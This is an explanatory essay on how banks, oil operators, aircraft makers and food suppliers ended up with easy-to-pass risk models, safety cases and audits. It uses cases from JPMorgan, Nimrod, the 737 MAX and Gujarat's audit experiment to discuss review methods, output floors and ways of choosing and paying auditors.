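The trades belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office had to stay within a limit on value at risk, a daily loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, which the bank's model set at 5% for this limit. In mid-2011 a senior trading manager asked the office's quantitative analyst for a new model that would give lower figures. That December the manager proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total on which capital requirements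 depend. He estimated that changes to models could remove $7 billion and changes to the investments only $2 billion.

In January 2012 the office broke its own limit and the limit for the whole bank for four days in a row. Staff hurried the new model through the bank's review group instead of selling anything, and the group approved it despite open questions about how it worked. On its first day, the new model cut the portfolio's measured risk by 50%. The office then bought billions of dollars more in derivatives. The portfolio tripled in the first three months of the year, from about $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. It never broke the limit again under the new model, though it would have under the old one.

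The bank withdrew the new model in May, and measured risk nearly doubled. Employees had been typing data into spreadsheets by hand, and errors in the formulas had made the risk look smaller. Another of the bank's models had predicted in February that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk manager had called that figure "garbage".

The analyst had an argument for replacing the old model. Losses should have exceeded its estimate on about 5 days in 100, but in the previous year they never did. If days are independent, the chance of that in 250 trading days is about 1 in 370,000, so the old model had probably been too strict in calm markets. That could justify replacing it, but not rushing through a new model with unresolved questions during a breach. This is a clear case of drift, because the bank made its test easier just after failing it, and emails show that staff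 wanted lower figures. The spreadsheet errors look like carelessness, and nothing in the letter suggests that anyone made them deliberately.

JPMorgan's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, then examined how the bank approved its models. It found 40 value-at-risk models in use that the bank's own reviewers had rejected. The bank had used another model for several years, but reviewers had never finished checking it because its developers had not supplied the documents.

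### Counting the bad days

A backtest compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. For trading risk, the Basel rules use a value at risk that losses should exceed on only 1% of days, an average of 2.5 days in a 250-day year. A day when losses exceed it is called an exception. Sizova (2022) describes the penalties under the older Basel rules in *Banks’ Next Top Model*. A bank multiplied its own risk estimate by at least 3 to find how much capital it needed. Up to four exceptions in a year put the model in the green zone, and the multiplier stayed at 3. In the yellow zone, the multiplier rose from 3.4 for five exceptions to 3.85 for nine, and the supervisor could forbid the model. Ten or more exceptions put the model in the red zone, where the multiplier was 4 and the supervisor had to forbid the model.

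Now suppose a bank's estimate is so low that losses exceed it on 2% of days. It should have five exceptions a year on average, but the number varies by chance. If days are independent, the probability of four or fewer is

0.98²⁵⁰ + 250(0.02)(0.98)²⁴⁹ + … + 158,882,750(0.02)⁴(0.98)²⁴⁶ ≈ 0.44.

If losses exceed a model's estimate twice as often as they should, the model still lands in the green zone in about 44% of years. An accurate model misses the green zone in about 11% of years. A stricter cut-off would catch more bad models but penalise more good ones.

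The penalties may not cancel the savings either. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a value at risk that losses exceed on 2% of days is about 12% lower than one that losses exceed on 1% of days. The last column of the table combines that saving with the average penalty.

| Share of days on which losses exceed the estimate | Chance of green zone | Chance of red zone | Average capital required (accurate model = 100) |
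|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.02% | 100 |
| 2% | 44% | 3% | 96 |
| 3% | 13% | 22% | 96 |

A bank with the 2% model comes out about 4% ahead and has only a 3% chance in a given year of landing in the red zone and losing the model. The calculation leaves out the supervisor's power to forbid a model in the yellow zone, which may worry a bank more than the multiplier does.

Sizova studied 17 American, Canadian and European banks, which reported 252 changes to their models between 2002 and 2019. Of these changes, 146 lowered the banks' capital requirements and 96 raised them. Each additional exception in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to change its model, although exceptions should have made a change more likely. Sizova concludes that the penalties give banks only weak reasons to improve their models or report risk truthfully.

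Among banks that disclosed the figures, a change that lowered requirements saved an average of more than $125 million in capital. Penalties added at least $11 million on average, counting the many quarters without one. Because they applied in only about 10% of cases, a typical penalty was probably nearer $110 million.

A change that lowers capital requirements can also be an improvement. On average the banks had 0.38 exceptions a quarter, fewer than the 0.63 that accurate models would produce, so their estimates were usually cautious. But between 2007 and 2010 the average rose to about 1.1, which means the models were least reliable during the crisis, when the capital mattered most.

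Default models are much harder to check this way. They usually predict a year ahead and data are scarce, as Colliard (2015) points out in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*. Suppose a supervisor looks at 100 firms from the safest German group, where the banks predicted a 0.06% default rate and the true rate was 0.53%. If defaults are independent, there is a 59% chance that none of the 100 firms defaults in a year, in which case the model looks fine. Behn and colleagues found the error by pooling tens of thousands of loans from 45 banks, while supervisors assessed one model at a time.

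### Approval, inspection and a floor

Requiring supervisors' approval is the most direct safeguard against a change like JPMorgan's, because the bank has to explain a lower risk figure before benefiting from it. Levin noted in his letter that regulators raised no objection at the time, even though the measured risk of the bank's credit derivatives fell by half overnight. He recommended standardised models and less freedom for banks to design their own. But approval does little about errors that come from a model's inputs. German supervisors had approved the models that Behn and colleagues studied, and the estimates still became less accurate for new loans.

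Inspectors can look at how a bank uses its models as well as how it designed them. The European Central Bank (ECB), which now supervises many of the German banks in the study, began a targeted review of internal models in 2017, with more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. The ECB reported in 2021 that the review had added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets. At the basic 8% rate, banks would need about €22 billion more capital. The increase shows that close inspection can raise a pass mark. It doesn't show how much of the shortfall was bias, because supervisors have little reason to look for models that are too strict. Sizova's results suggest that the quality of supervision matters. Banks whose supervisors had more training had fewer exceptions after changing a model that had already drawn a penalty.

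An output floor is a minimum, set by the regulator, for the capital requirement a bank calculates with its own model. The Basel Committee agreed in 2017 to set it at 72.5% of what the standard approach would require. The floor limits what a bank can gain from an easy test, even if nobody detects the bias.

The German figures give a rough idea of the floor's effect. A flat 8% charge on the €1,003 billion of unsecured loans would have required about €80 billion of capital, almost exactly what the actual default rates implied. The banks' estimates produced a requirement of €46 billion. A floor of 72.5% of the flat charge would have raised that to €58 billion, closing a little over a third of the gap to €80 billion.

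The floor brings back the problem that Basel II was meant to solve. Once a bank is at the floor, another €100 unsecured loan adds €5.80 to its capital requirement whether the borrower is very safe or quite risky. The bank no longer saves capital by lending to the safe borrower, and the risky one pays more interest.

In Colliard's theoretical model, a minimum that ignores risk restricts lending by the safest banks, because their honest estimates fall below it. With less credit available, interest rates rise. Riskier banks that are still above the minimum then earn more from each extra loan, so they have more to gain from an optimistic model that lets them lend more. Colliard prefers to penalise banks whose losses are unlikely under their own models, but recognises that this fails when losses are so large that the bank collapses and cannot pay. The argument does not establish how large either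 effect would be in practice.

Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. The European Union's 2024 law set it at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030. Britain postponed its start to January 2027. The United States already had a stricter minimum. Under the Collins amendment of 2010, large banks cannot use their models to go below the standard requirement at all.

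## Reviewing the document: safety cases, oil-spill plans and aircraft

A bank supervisor can impose an output floor because the standard approach gives a second figure for every loan. No formula gives the right amount of protection for an oil platform, so a regulator has to read an operator's analysis to challenge it.

### Receiving, checking and accepting

At a minimum, a regulator receives the firm's document. American chemical companies, for example, file a summary of their accident plans with EPA and carry on working. Other regulators check that the document is complete, as state pipeline inspectors do with their short form. The strongest power is acceptance, where work may not start until the regulator agrees with the firm's argument.

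The difference between filing a document and needing it accepted matters most when officials are busy. A plant can run even if nobody reads its filed plan, but a platform that needs acceptance stays idle until officials review its document, so its owner has good reason to answer questions quickly. Acceptance also puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must show that its analysis is adequate before starting, whereas an inspector at a working plant must first find a fault.

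Accepting a firm's plan can weaken the firm's responsibility for it, as FSIS feared. If officials accept a document they don't understand, they also endorse a test that may be easy.

### The offshore safety case

In 1988 escaping oil and gas caught fire and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its installation is safe enough to run. Britain put this into law in 1992. Operating without an accepted case is an offence, according to *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), a review of the current rules by their enforcer, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

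HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, explains that an operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that it will control them as the law requires. The operator must also consider further safety measures, analyse the benefit of each and judge which are reasonably practicable. If the factory's tank stood on a platform, its owner would have to consider options beyond the alarm and the shut-off, such as a second sensor, and justify leaving them out. An operator also may not keep an essential part of the argument in a separate document, as some meat plants did with their controls.

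HSE's *Framework diagram safety case assessment* sets out an initial review, in which HSE returns any case that has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then assess their own subjects, such as diving or electrical control, using a separate guide for each. The regime also includes a weaker form of review. Before building a new installation, an operator notifies HSE of the design. HSE comments on anything that might later make the safety case unacceptable, but the operator does not need its agreement.

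This work takes expert staff. The division responsible employs around 140 engineers and scientists, according to *HM Specialist Inspector*, an HSE advertisement for a post paying £73,335 to £77,003 a year. These staff also regulate pipelines, mines and renewable energy. *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (Brighton and colleagues, 1995) reports that HSE assessed about 250 cases in two years early in the regime.

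Operators pay for the inspectors' time. Between 2015 and 2018, 320 installations had to move to revised rules. HSE charged about £8,100 per installation for its review, while the operators' own costs averaged about £130,000, roughly 16 times as much.

At first, operators had to submit a new case every three years. Since the 2005 rules, a case lasts for the life of the installation. The operator needs fresh acceptance before making a significant change. It must also review the whole case at least every five years, but it sends HSE only a summary of that review. A platform that wears out gradually, without any single large change, can therefore run for many years without another full assessment. HSE (2025) lists problems that include failure to comply with the safety case, "particularly in late life".

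### What is known of the results

The head of HSE's offshore division wrote in 2006 that incidents had fallen and that he believed the safety case rules had played a significant part. In the 2020 review, 95% of industry respondents, 93% of inspectors and 86% of workers' representatives agreed that the regime was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. All of these people work within the regime, and few could have compared it with another.

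Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for better evidence on whether safety cases work and found very little. The three researchers were at the University of York, a centre of work on safety cases, and in *Safety Cases* they called the evidence base "poor". The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews. They noted that most other safety practices also lack good evidence, and that this lack does not prove safety cases ineffective.

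Leak records are more objective. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) counts eight major releases of oil or gas in 2012 and one in 2021. Provisional figures in *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the industry's trade body, OEUK, show none in 2024 or 2025.

Leaks have probably become less frequent relative to production, although the reported rate was the same in 2012 and 2021, at 67 releases of all sizes for every million barrels a day. The reporting rules widened between those years, and operators reported 28 of the 91 releases in 2021 only because of European requirements that began in 2015. Without those 28, the rate would have been about 46. The figures cannot show what safety cases achieved, because every installation already needed one in 2012.

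An accepted safety case does not guarantee good practice. Inspectors rated 26% of the subjects they examined in 2021 as poor or worse, and 30% in 2024 (Moore, 2025, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*). HSE visits weaker operators more often, so these figures overstate the problems at a typical installation, and the rise may only reflect which installations it visited.

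One recurring failure is in isolation, which means closing off and emptying equipment before someone opens it. An inspector quoted in HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) said the problem was people not following the procedures, rather than the procedures themselves. Yet HSE also found companies whose own rules allowed weaker isolation than HSE's guidance does, and risk assessments that staff had copied and pasted from other jobs.

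People consulted for the 2020 review complained that safety cases were growing longer and more repetitive, and had become too large and complex to be useful to the workforce.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

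Military aircraft had needed safety cases since 2002. BAE Systems, which made the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

The safety case listed the fire hazard at this duct as H73. But BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

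A very modest review would have exposed the gaps. If 40% of the entries are open, a reader who picks five at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturers fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Nimrods had therefore flown with all three for only about half of the 30 years, so the record was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. Haddon-Cave thought that the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

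This was the Nimrod's first safety case under the new rules, so the test was easy from the start and had not weakened over time. Ignorance explains part of the failure, since the ministry gained nothing by overlooking a fire hazard in its own aircraft, but it does not explain why BAE hid the unfinished work from its customer.

Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this in support of properly used safety cases. Critics such as Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, think the problem is deeper, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. Habli and colleagues consider this objection credible. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". In the speech *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave listed "prior assumptions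 of safety" among the faults of the military system, along with audits that examined only the process.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

On 15 June 2010, eight weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, executives of five oil companies appeared before Congress. Each company had a plan of more than 500 pages for dealing with a spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Press Herald reported that the same small Texas subcontractor had written all five. Four discussed protecting walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for three million years. Three gave a telephone number for a marine scientist who had died in 2005.

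*Oil companies' disaster plans criticized* (Schmitz, 2010) reports that the wildlife in the plans seems to have come from material on the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. Ed Markey, the congressman who raised the errors, said the five plans overlapped by 90%. Wolfarth, writing for a group that monitors corporate public relations, reports that the Department of the Interior had approved the plans.

Companies that face the same danger may reasonably use the same plan, as Wolfarth acknowledges. But copying also repeats mistakes, and five approvals of copied text give little more assurance than one. If each review had an even chance of catching the reference to walruses, and the reviews were independent, all four plans would have been approved only about 6% of the time. The reviewers may not have compared the plans with conditions in the Gulf, or may have treated familiar text as already checked.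 They may also have noticed the reference and thought it harmless.

Including walruses did no harm and saved no company money, so the error points to carelessness rather than self-interest. The companies had more to gain from the plans' identical assurances about clean-up equipment, which resemble the promises in Clarke's fantasy documents. Testing those assurances takes expertise, but anyone can look up where walruses live. An official who noticed the error would have had good reason to ask whether the plan's claims about response capacity were also copied from elsewhere.

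### A stronger system with the same rating

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It did so repeatedly before two crashes that killed 346 people, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by its consequences. Under American guidance, a "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. A fleet that flies a million hours a year could therefore stay within the guidance with ten major failures a year, but only one catastrophic failure in 1,000 years. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

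Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The system took its reading from a single sensor on each flight. Accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time, so the tests were easier for the pilots than the real emergency.

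In the original design, MCAS worked at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the rating did not change. The Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded that Boeing had failed to report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The FAA therefore had no new analysis that might have led it to reconsider the rating or the assumption about pilots.

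Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, some Boeing employees can approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA initially reserved the right to review MCAS but, late in the process, delegated final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The agency did not examine the system in detail until after the first crash.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a follow-up published in 2021, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA still significantly misunderstood MCAS. A check for missing paperwork would therefore not have helped much. The inspectors also judged the process inadequate for new systems on older models, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA's oversight, urges further reform*.

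MCAS is a clear example of drift, because the system grew more powerful while its rating stayed the same. The evidence on motive is mixed. The Inspector General found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA in those years had faced undue pressure, but none of those findings related directly to the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, however, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training the MAX would require. More training would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines.

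### An order for the review

Some of the warning signs in these cases were easier to spot than others. A reviewer can look for the easiest ones first and return a bad document before asking specialists to spend weeks on it. A review of the factory's tank might go like this.

1. Check that the document describes this factory. Call some of the telephone numbers, confirm that the listed equipment exists and compare the text with other firms' plans.
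2. Count the hazards that the engineers have left open or unrated. If any of them could kill people, send the document back.
3. Write the date of each rating next to the date of the last change to the equipment it covers. If the factory has doubled the speed at which it fills the tank since the engineers rated overfilling, they must rate it again.
4. Choose the worst few hazards, and have a specialist follow each from its causes to the evidence for its safeguards. Reject a clean record as evidence unless it covers the present design and is long enough to mean something. Ask which further measures the firm considered and why it turned them down.
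5. Visit the factory and test a few claims. Time the operators as they respond to the alarm, with the other alarms that would sound in a real emergency.
6. Record the reasons for accepting the document and the changes that would reopen the decision. If the firm makes one of those changes, the regulator should review it and not delegate the decision back to the firm.

The first three steps need little engineering knowledge, which matters for regulators that are short of specialists, such as the American state pipeline inspectors. The first step would have caught the walruses in the oil-spill plans, the second would have caught the unfinished Nimrod analysis, and the third would have caught the old MCAS rating if the reviewer had known about the change.

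Reading entries at random is likely to reveal widespread neglect but can easily miss a single serious error. If one rating in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who reads five has a 5% chance of seeing it. The third and fourth steps therefore direct the reviewer to out-of-date ratings and the hazards that could do the most harm.

### Reviews that did not end in disaster

Investigators studied the Nimrod and 737 MAX cases, like Rasmussen's accidents, because they ended in disaster. These cases therefore cannot show how often reviews fail or how well the warning signs predict danger.

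The spill plans are a partial exception. Only BP's well had blown out, and Congress read the other four companies' plans because they operated in the same waters. Those plans had much the same faults, so BP was not the only company with a poor plan. However, one subcontractor wrote all five, so they are closer to one example than to five. HSE's inspections are broader evidence, because they found copied risk assessments and ignored procedures at installations that had not had a disaster.

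Even a useful sign will produce many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 documents describe dangerous plants, and that a sign such as copied text appears in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The sign will then appear in 40 documents from dangerous plants, missing the other ten, and in 190 from safe ones. Only 17% of the flagged documents come from dangerous plants, compared with 5% of all the documents, so the sign justifies a closer look but not an automatic rejection.

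Regulators could find out how good their reviews are without waiting for accidents. The sausage maker in the FSIS model plan tests its magnets with planted metal. A regulator could similarly plant faults in trial documents, such as an outdated rating or an alarm and a shut-off that share a sensor, and give them to reviewers who don't know which documents are trials. The share of faulty trial documents that the reviewers accept would be an estimate of the review's false pass rate, at least for the kinds of fault that the regulator planted.

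## Hiring outside auditors

Many regulators have too few experts to review firms' documents. A rule can instead require a firm to hire an outside auditor, who visits the site, checks it against a standard and writes a report. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor.

*Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) describes a conflict of interest in the food industry. Supermarkets and manufacturers require their suppliers to have a safety certificate. The suppliers pay for the audit and want the cheapest certificate they can get, so an auditor who wants their business has a reason to be less rigorous. Lytton and McAllister see the same conflict wherever the audited firm pays the auditor.

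When firms choose their own auditors, audits can gradually get easier even if every auditor is honest. Suppose two auditors start with 100 factories each. The strict one fails 20% of its clients every year, the lenient one fails 2%, and each factory that fails moves to the other auditor. The strict auditor loses clients until it has about 18, when as many factories arrive each year as leave. By then, the share of factories that fail each year has dropped from 11% to less than 4%, although neither auditor has relaxed its standards. Competition between banks could similarly favour the most optimistic estimate of a borrower's risk.

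### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

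The scheme had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, though the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

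Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

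Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that dust from boiler chimneys was between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of these plants. The engineers found 19% of the plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, the true rates are higher.

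| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit when engineers repeated them | 44% | 39% |
| Readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| False pass rate | 65% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Plants had passed under the old system because auditors reported false measurements, not because the government had set lax pollution limits.

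### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

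The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close it or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was over the limit but below 1.5 times it. More honest audits thus reduced pollution mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

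Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the common pool, the higher fee and the repeat measurements together, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from each. They expected the parts to depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can collect a higher fee without doing more work. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even when someone checks the readings.

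Bonuses for accuracy started a year later, so there is some separate evidence on them. The pollution auditors reported under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

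### Rated "superior" before an outbreak

Private food audits in the United States have the same conflict of interest, usually without the repeat measurements. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America killed nine people and made at least 691 ill. In March 2008, the auditor AIB International had given the company's plant in Georgia 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. Kellogg relied on AIB's audits when it bought from the plant, according to Supermarket News.

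Bart Stupak, the congressman who led a hearing on the outbreak, pointed out that the Peanut Corporation had chosen and paid AIB. In *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* (Stupak, 2009), he contrasted AIB's rating with audits by Nestlé's own staff. These auditors worked for a buyer that stood to lose from contaminated ingredients. At the Peanut Corporation's Georgia plant in 2002, they found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan for controlling bacteria such as salmonella. They found similar problems at its Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from the company.

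The comparison is suggestive, but the audits were years apart, and conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation. Georgia's state inspectors, who had no client to please, visited in June and October 2008 and reported no serious problems left uncorrected. A second private auditor had given the plant 91 out of 100 that April. A former manager said staff cleaned the plant thoroughly only before the announced annual audit, and that it was "a mess" again within weeks. AIB's chief executive gave the auditor's side in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009).

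The company also had test results, which no auditor saw, showing salmonella in its products. It shipped those products after a second test came back negative. Allowing a retest after a failure makes any test easier to pass.

But an earlier private audit had shown that the Georgia plant had no critical control points, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). Anyone who read that audit could have learned that the plant had no plan for killing salmonella.

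### A melon farm's score goes up

In 2011 listeria on cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado infected at least 146 people and killed at least 30. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes two audits of the farm's packing shed. The farm had picked Primus Labs from a retailer's list of about ten audit companies, and Primus subcontracted the work.

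In August 2010, the farm chlorinated the water that cooled its melons, and the auditor gave it 95%. The farm then replaced the cooler with second-hand potato-washing equipment and stopped using chlorine. In July 2011, another auditor spent about four hours there and noted on the front page of his report that the wash water contained no disinfectant. He gave the farm 96%, again a "superior" rating. FDA officials later named the equipment and the untreated water as two probable causes of the outbreak.

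The auditor took off no points for the water because Primus deducted points only for breaking FDA regulations. The FDA had published guidance on melons but no regulations specific to cantaloupe processing. The subcontractor's president told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions". The audit was therefore easy on the most important danger, and the score could not fall when the farm became more dangerous.

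The farm's owners seem not to have known about the danger, since they bought the new equipment to make their melons safer. They said the 2010 auditor had suggested replacing the old cooler, but he told the committee's staff that he did not remember advising them. An FDA official considered such advice a conflict of interest, because an auditor who recommends equipment may later have to grade it.

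Primus passed between 97.5% and 98.7% of the facilities it audited each year from 2008 to 2010. Most of those facilities may have been safe. But if 10% were unsafe, an auditor that failed only 2% of all facilities must have passed at least 80% of the unsafe ones.

Investigators looked at these audits because people had died. But officials told the committee that auditors used similar practices in thousands of other food inspections, according to a letter its Democratic members sent to the FDA (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2012). The letter also describes an egg producer that AIB rated "superior" two months before another salmonella outbreak. Federal inspectors later found manure piled eight feet high there.

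### Which auditors report more

Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply clothing brands and other companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when everyone on it was a man.

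*Monitoring the Monitors*, a 2014 summary of the research, describes audits by all-male teams and by returning auditors as more lax. That is plausible, but the study counted violations auditors reported, and nobody repeated the inspections to check, as the engineers did in Gujarat. A returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory fixed some after the first visit.

The finding on returning auditors supports rotation, but Gujarat shows rotation isn't enough. Auditors there already had to leave a plant after three years, yet most violations still went unreported because the plant chose the next auditor.

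### When firms report themselves

An audit can also affect how closely the government watches a firm. Under the Audit Policy, a self-policing programme that EPA launched in 1995, a firm pays a reduced penalty or none if it finds a violation in its own operations, reports it promptly and fixes it. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations this way between 1997 and 2003.

In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2007) found that regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had reported themselves, especially those with good past records. The self-reporting facilities' compliance records then improved. If self-reporting caused the improvement, regulators were right to spend their time elsewhere.

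But the facilities chose whether to report themselves, and those that did may already have been improving. Toffel and Short cite research finding that firms are most likely to come forward when they fear being caught, for instance after a recent inspection. The inspection could have caused both the report and the improvement.

Reduced scrutiny can also make a compliance record look better. Suppose a factory commits eight violations a year and inspectors catch half of them. If they start visiting half as often and catch only a quarter, the number on record falls from four to two, even though the factory still commits eight. Counting violations per inspection would correct for fewer visits, but not for more lenient inspectors. The later finding that toxic releases also fell at such facilities helps because it does not depend on inspectors' records.

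### Audits after a chemical accident

A chemical company's own staff can carry out the audit that EPA's accident rules require every three years, but the 2024 amendments require an outside auditor after a reportable accident. Apart from the fee for the audit, the auditor may not gain from the result, and nobody on the audit team may take a job with the company for two years afterwards. The findings must go to the board of directors' audit committee, if there is one.

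Companies object that outside auditors cost more than the plant's own engineers and know less about the plant, and that too few auditors are qualified. In 2019, EPA accepted the case against a 2017 requirement similar to the current one and repealed it. In February 2026, it proposed relaxing the current requirement.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a different objection. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on taking a job does not stop the company from hiring the same auditor for the next audit, so a lenient auditor can still expect repeat business. The rule also has no provision for repeating a sample of the auditor's work. Like the rule, Gujarat's original safeguards relied on qualifications and the threat of punishment, and they did not prevent false reports.

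### Choices in designing an audit

Lawmakers who require outside audits, as California has begun to do for AI developers, must decide who selects the auditor. A list of approved auditors, like the one Jensen Farms received, excludes the worst but leaves the firm free to pick the most lenient of the rest. Suppose a list has ten auditors, who pass 5%, 10% and so on up to 50% of the unsafe firms they audit. An unsafe firm that knows the auditors well will choose the one at 50%. Random assignment would cut its chance of passing to 27.5%, without any auditor becoming stricter. Random assignment is harder in a field with only two or three competent auditors, some of whom may also work for the firm as consultants.

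The industry can still fund the audits. If every firm pays a levy into a common pool, no firm can withhold an auditor's fee because it dislikes the report. The fee has to cover the cost of the work, and the pool should also pay for repeating a sample of that work.

Auditors also need enough access to see the site on an ordinary day. Jensen Farms knew the date of its audit at least two weeks ahead. Primus did 665 unscheduled audits in 2008 but only 153 in 2010, about 1% of its yearly total. Its auditor took no samples at the farm. When the FDA took 39 in September 2011, 13 contained listeria. If a third of the surfaces had already been contaminated in July, five random swabs would have had an 87% chance of finding it:

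1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87.

The rule must also specify who sees the auditor's report. Primus told the committee that it had never reported a finding to any authority, even when conditions were so bad that the auditor stopped the audit. The farm's distributor looked mainly at the score and asked growers who had passed to fix problems only if a buyer requested it. In Gujarat, the regulator receives the auditor's full report. But firms may then hide problems from the auditor, and firms that can choose their auditor will prefer one who writes little down. Reducing penalties for problems that firms disclose themselves, as EPA's Audit Policy does, may offset some of this.

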